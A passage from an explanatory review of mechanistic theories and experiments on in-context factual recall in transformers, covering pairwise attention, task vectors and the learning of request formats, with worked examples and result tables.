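where each bracket is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it isn't. For the capital of Egypt, Cairo scores 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. Tokyo and Arabic each score 0, because Tokyo has only the right type and Arabic belongs only to the right subject. Yen scores −1. This is close to the additive account that Chughtai and colleagues gave of recall in Pythia.

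Bare pairs contain no type token, so the relation head designed for them instead attends to the demonstrated answers and raises the score of every answer of the same type. After "Tokyo" and "Santiago", it would promote all capitals. The subject head keeps its stored links between subjects and attributes and only has to attend to the most recent subject.

The researchers proved that, starting from the hand-designed weights, one or two steps of training lead to perfect accuracy on bare pairs, even for held-out subjects. The proof assumes large numbers of subjects and a fine-tuning set that contains every possible answer. The set needn't contain every subject, because subjects share answers, as many landmarks share a country. In their experiments, accuracy on held-out subjects rose with the number of different answers in the fine-tuning set. Capitals are a difficult case for this explanation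 because countries don't share them. If fine-tuning left out Egypt, it would also leave out Cairo, and a relation head of this kind couldn't promote Cairo.

When the researchers trained such a model from scratch, two heads took on the predicted roles. But they note that a different random starting point can produce a subject head that promotes the subject's own answers instead of suppressing all others. A model with 2,048 subjects had heads that matched the design less closely than those of a model with 256, and it was less accurate on held-out subjects, although both models recalled the facts perfectly in the original format.

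The relation head in this design reads only the demonstrated answers, not their subjects, so "Japan → Santiago, Chile → Tokyo" would work as well as the correct pairs. Reading only the answers is enough when each answer belongs to only one type, and Gemma 2 2B seems to treat athletes and their sports in a similar way. But the design doesn't fit Gemma's results on capitals, where the model mostly failed when Bakalova and colleagues substituted mismatched pairs.

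### When relations share their answers

Huang and colleagues studied a case in which the pairing of people with answers matters, because every relation has the same set of possible answers. In their illustration, Jack was born in Boston and worked in New York, while Alice was born in New York and worked in Boston. The model can't tell from the city names alone whether a prompt is about birthplaces or workplaces, so it must check which person goes with which city.

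Each prompt in the *in-context factual recall* task is a sequence (s₁, a₁, s₂, a₂, s₃) followed by an end token. Here a₁ and a₂ are the answers for subjects s₁ and s₂ under a hidden relation, and the model must supply a₃, the answer for s₃ under the same relation.

The model has one attention head followed by an MLP. The researchers built the MLP by hand to store each fact as a triplet of subject, relation and answer. Given the sum of the vectors for any two parts, the MLP returns the third. For example, it returns "capital of" for "Japan" and "Tokyo", and "Cairo" for "Egypt" and "capital of". The hidden units square their input, so a unit that responds to both parts of a fact adds (1 + 1)² = 4 to the score of the missing part. No wrong candidate of the same kind scores more than 2.

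The model answers in two steps. It first outputs the relation at the end token. It then adds the relation to the prompt, attends to the last subject, and uses the MLP to retrieve the answer.

Naming the relation is the harder step because the attention head adds everything it reads into one vector. If it reads Japan, Tokyo, Chile and Santiago with equal weight, the sum is the same whether Japan goes with Tokyo or with Santiago. The trained head avoids this problem with *pairwise attention*, which gives both tokens in a pair the same weight but gives one pair more weight than the other. The tokens' strengths in the sum show which ones belong together.

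### An example with three countries

Suppose the world contains only Japan, Chile and Egypt, and only the cities Tokyo, Santiago and Cairo. There are six ways to assign one city to each country, and the model stores each of them as a relation. Because the MLP squares its input, the score of a relation r is

score(r) = Σₛ (v(s) + v(r(s)))²

where v is the attention weight on a token, r(s) is the city that relation r assigns to country s, and the sum runs over the three countries. A city that isn't in the prompt has a weight of zero.

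The table gives the scores after the prompt "Japan, Tokyo, Chile, Santiago, Egypt" for three patterns of attention. In the last column, Japan and Tokyo each have a weight of 1/3, and Chile and Santiago each have 1/6.

| Cities assigned to Japan, Chile, Egypt | Equal weight on all six tokens | Equal weight on the two pairs | More weight on the Japan pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo, Santiago, Cairo (correct) | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
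| Santiago, Tokyo, Cairo | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Tokyo, Cairo, Santiago | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| Santiago, Cairo, Tokyo | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| Cairo, Tokyo, Santiago | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| Cairo, Santiago, Tokyo | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.33 |

In the last column, the correct relation scores (1/3 + 1/3)² + (1/6 + 1/6)² = 0.556. The relation that swaps Tokyo and Santiago scores (1/3 + 1/6)² + (1/6 + 1/3)² = 0.500. The model divides these scores by a number called the *temperature* before it converts them into probabilities. With a temperature of 0.01, the lead of 0.056 makes the correct relation about 260 times as likely as the swapped one.

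Training goes through the three columns in order. The model begins with equal weights on all tokens and can't distinguish the relations. It then learns to ignore Egypt and the end token, which carry no information about the relation. This rules out the four relations that assign Tokyo or Santiago to Egypt, but leaves the correct relation tied with the swapped one.

Ordinary training can't break this tie, because the two pairs play identical roles. The researchers therefore add a small random change to the weights. The correct relation's lead over the swapped one is

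2 (v(Japan) − v(Chile)) (v(Tokyo) − v(Santiago))

The lead is positive only if both differences have the same sign, so extra weight on Japan helps only if Tokyo also has more weight than Santiago. Evening out the weights within each pair never reduces the lead and usually increases it, so training pushes the two tokens of a pair towards the same weight. Chance determines which pair ends up with more weight.

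### How few examples are enough

Huang and colleagues prove that their model needs very few fine-tuning prompts to reach at least 99% accuracy. The required number grows *polylogarithmically* with the number of stored facts, which means no faster than some fixed power of the logarithm of that number. The theorem doesn't specify the power, but if it were three, going from a thousand facts to a million would double the logarithm, so the model would need eight times as many prompts. The guarantee holds with high probability because the prompts and the small change to the weights are random.

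The theorem assumes that much of the work is already done:

- The MLP contains every fact from the start and doesn't change.
- Fine-tuning changes only how much attention each position receives. That amounts to 13 numbers, six for naming the relation and seven for retrieving the answer.
- Every fine-tuning prompt comes with the name of its relation as well as the right answer.
- Any two demonstrated pairs fit at most one relation.

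In the experiments, eight prompts were often enough for high accuracy. The assumptions above make this less surprising. Pairs occupy the same positions in every prompt, so the model can learn where to attend without learning anything about particular subjects.

The theorem also requires that a fixed share of prompts have misleading alternatives, such as a relation that swaps the two demonstrated answers. Without swapped alternatives, the model could succeed by weighting both pairs equally.

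This model must name the relation before it answers. If it answered directly in the three-country example, it would give Tokyo, Santiago and Cairo equal scores whatever its attention weights, so its accuracy couldn't exceed one third. GPT-J answers "Cairo" without first writing "capital of", but its earlier layers could identify the relation and its later layers could use it to retrieve the answer. The injection experiments with function vectors are consistent with this division between layers, but the theorem doesn't show that a deeper model would learn the division without being told the relation.

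The proof establishes exact pairwise attention only for three subjects. For more than three subjects, it shows that the model favours one pair while its weights stay fairly close to equal. In experiments with eight subjects, pairwise attention also appeared with three demonstrations, and when the MLP learned the facts in training rather than having them built in.

Large models may not need pairwise attention. An early layer can add information about Japan to the vector at "Tokyo", and a later head can then read the whole pair from that one position. Consistent with this, the function-vector heads in Gemma 2 2B read mostly from the demonstrated answers. If they used pairwise attention, they would read as much from the countries as from the answers.

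### Adding a task vector to the query

In Huang and colleagues' model, the vectors for Egypt and Cairo are unrelated, and only the MLP links them. Bu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Provable In-Context Vector Arithmetic via Retrieving Task Concepts*, propose a theory in which the vectors themselves contain the link. It builds on the vector arithmetic that Merullo and colleagues found in GPT-2 Medium:

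vector(Cairo) ≈ vector(Egypt) + task vector

In the theory, an answer's vector has two parts: a marker a for its type, such as "capital", and a component b that distinguishes it from other answers of that type. A subject's vector contains the b component of each of its answers, but only a tenth of each marker. For Egypt, with one capital and one language, this gives

vector(Egypt) = 0.1 a_capital + b_capital + 0.1 a_language + b_language

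The demonstrations lead the model to add a_capital. If these components have length one and are at right angles, the result's similarity (dot product) is 2.1 with Cairo, 1.1 with Arabic, and 0.1 with a capital that has the opposite b component. Cairo scores highest because it matches both the type and the subject, as it does in Vasudeva and colleagues' design.

Bu and colleagues prove that a one-layer transformer can learn this arithmetic from question-and-answer sentences and then also answer bare pairs with arbitrarily small error. Training on bare pairs alone fails in their model, because the transformer memorises features of individual words instead of learning the task vector.

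That doesn't directly contradict Vasudeva and colleagues, whose model learned well from bare pairs, because their model had already learned the facts in an earlier stage. Bu and colleagues' question sentences also give more help, since each contains a token with the task vector already in it, roughly as if the word "capital" had the vector a_capital. Neither paper establishes what kind of text a large model needs.

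The theory also allows only two possible answers per task, because each task's b component has only two possible values. A real task such as naming a country's capital has almost 200. Bu and colleagues claim only that the theory describes some factual tasks with single-token answers.

A shuffled prompt can help distinguish the three theories. In Bu and colleagues' model, attention does not depend on token order, so swapping Tokyo and Santiago in the demonstrations changes nothing. The swap also has no effect on Vasudeva and colleagues' relation head, but in Huang and colleagues' model it indicates a different relation. Gemma's failure with mismatched countries and capitals is therefore evidence for a theory in which the pairing matters, at least for capitals. A large model could still identify the relation from the pairs and then add a task vector to the query, so the theories may describe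 different stages of the same process.

A model may also learn from demonstrations without forming a compact task vector. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, trained small transformers on tasks such as estimating a linear function from examples. None of the tasks involves stored facts, so the results apply to recall only by analogy. In a three-layer model, they copied an internal state from a prompt with demonstrations into a prompt without them. This gave a mean squared error of about 0.25, compared with 1.2 for random guessing. Real demonstrations gave somewhat better results.

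This worked only when nothing separated each input from its output in the training prompts. With a separator, which corresponds to the arrow in "Japan → Tokyo", Yang and colleagues found no sign of a task vector. In deeper models, the information seemed to be spread across layers. They strengthened the vector by adding a training objective that rewarded the model for solving the task from the vector alone. This suggests that ordinary training does little to make a model store a task in a form that researchers can easily move.

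### Learning how to answer a form of request

*Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* compares real language models with and without earlier training on varied forms of request, using invented facts. In the main experiment, two copies of Pythia-410M first learned 1,000 fictional capitals. One copy saw them only as statements, such as "The capital of A is B," while the other saw them in five forms, including a question and an instruction. Both were then trained identically on 1,000 new capitals, written only as statements.

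The researchers tested both models on 300 of the new facts. Both completed statements correctly more than 99% of the time. Neither had seen the list form "- Capital of X:". The five-form model nearly always completed it correctly, while the statement-only model always failed. Four times as much training on the new facts didn't help the statement-only model, so weak memorisation can't explain its failure.

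The earlier training didn't need to contain useful facts. The table shows the share of new capitals the model produced after different kinds of earlier training.

| Earlier training | "- Capital of X:" | "The capital of X:" |
|---|---|---|
| Capitals, statements only | 0.000 | 0.024 |
| Capitals, five forms | 0.977 | 0.993 |
| False capitals, one form | 0.639 | 0.724 |
| Currencies, two forms | 0.900 | 0.987 |

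Training on false capitals or on currencies must have taught the model something about how to respond to requests that end in a colon, since it can't have taught the model the new capitals. This skill had limits, as the five-form model reached only 22.7% on "X capital:".

To find out what differed inside the statement-only model, the researchers ran it on the list form and replaced its state at layer 4 of 24 with one from a different prompt. They made the replacement at the last token of the request, just before the answer.

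| Source of the replacement state | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No replacement | 0.000 |
| Statement about the same capital | 0.963 |
| Statement about another country's capital | 0.951 |
| Statement about a currency | 0.946 |
| Statement about a population | 0.928 |
| "The weather today is" | 0.734 |
| Random state of the same size | 0.000 |

The reverse replacement, which put a list-form state into a statement, reduced accuracy from 0.997 to 0.023. Replacing the state at the country's name had no effect.

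A state taken from a statement about another country can't contain the right capital, so the answer must come from what the model has stored. In the currency result, the state comes from a prompt about the wrong relation, but later layers can still read "Capital of X" in the request. The replacement state therefore seems to supply neither the fact nor the relation, and more likely signals that the answer comes next.

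Most of this signal lies in a single direction. The prompts "The value of X is" and "The value of X:" name no particular relation and differ only in their endings. Adding the difference between their resulting states to the list-form state raised accuracy from 0.000 to 0.921.

The state also matters while the model is learning. In another experiment, the researchers trained the statement-only model on the same sentences but shifted its state before each answer towards the states for other request forms. Later, without these shifts, the model answered 94.3% of requests in the form "The capital of X:", compared with 2.4% after normal training and 10.0% after training with random shifts.

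None of these experiments used demonstrations, but they suggest that demonstrations could help in a way that doesn't depend on the relation. "Japan → Tokyo" shows that an answer directly follows an arrow, and this might move the state at the last arrow in the same direction as the word "is" does. Such an effect could explain why Nadaf's vectors improved accuracy on prompts that already stated the relation. It couldn't be enough for "Egypt →", because that prompt has no words such as "Capital of" from which later layers could extract the relation.

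Researchers could test this by placing a few familiar capitals, in the list form, before the request that the statement-only model gets wrong. If the model's accuracy rose and its final state moved along the "is" direction, the demonstrations would be supplying the missing signal. Repeating the test with bare pairs would show how much more the model needs when the demonstrations must also supply the relation.

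The effect may be smaller in models with broader training. Qwen2.5-1.5B answered 60.3% of list-form requests without earlier training on other forms, and 99.7% with it. The new facts were also unusual because each appeared about eleven times, always in the same wording. The fact that Cairo is the capital of Egypt probably appears in thousands of different sentences in a model's training data, so recalling it is less likely to depend on one form of request.
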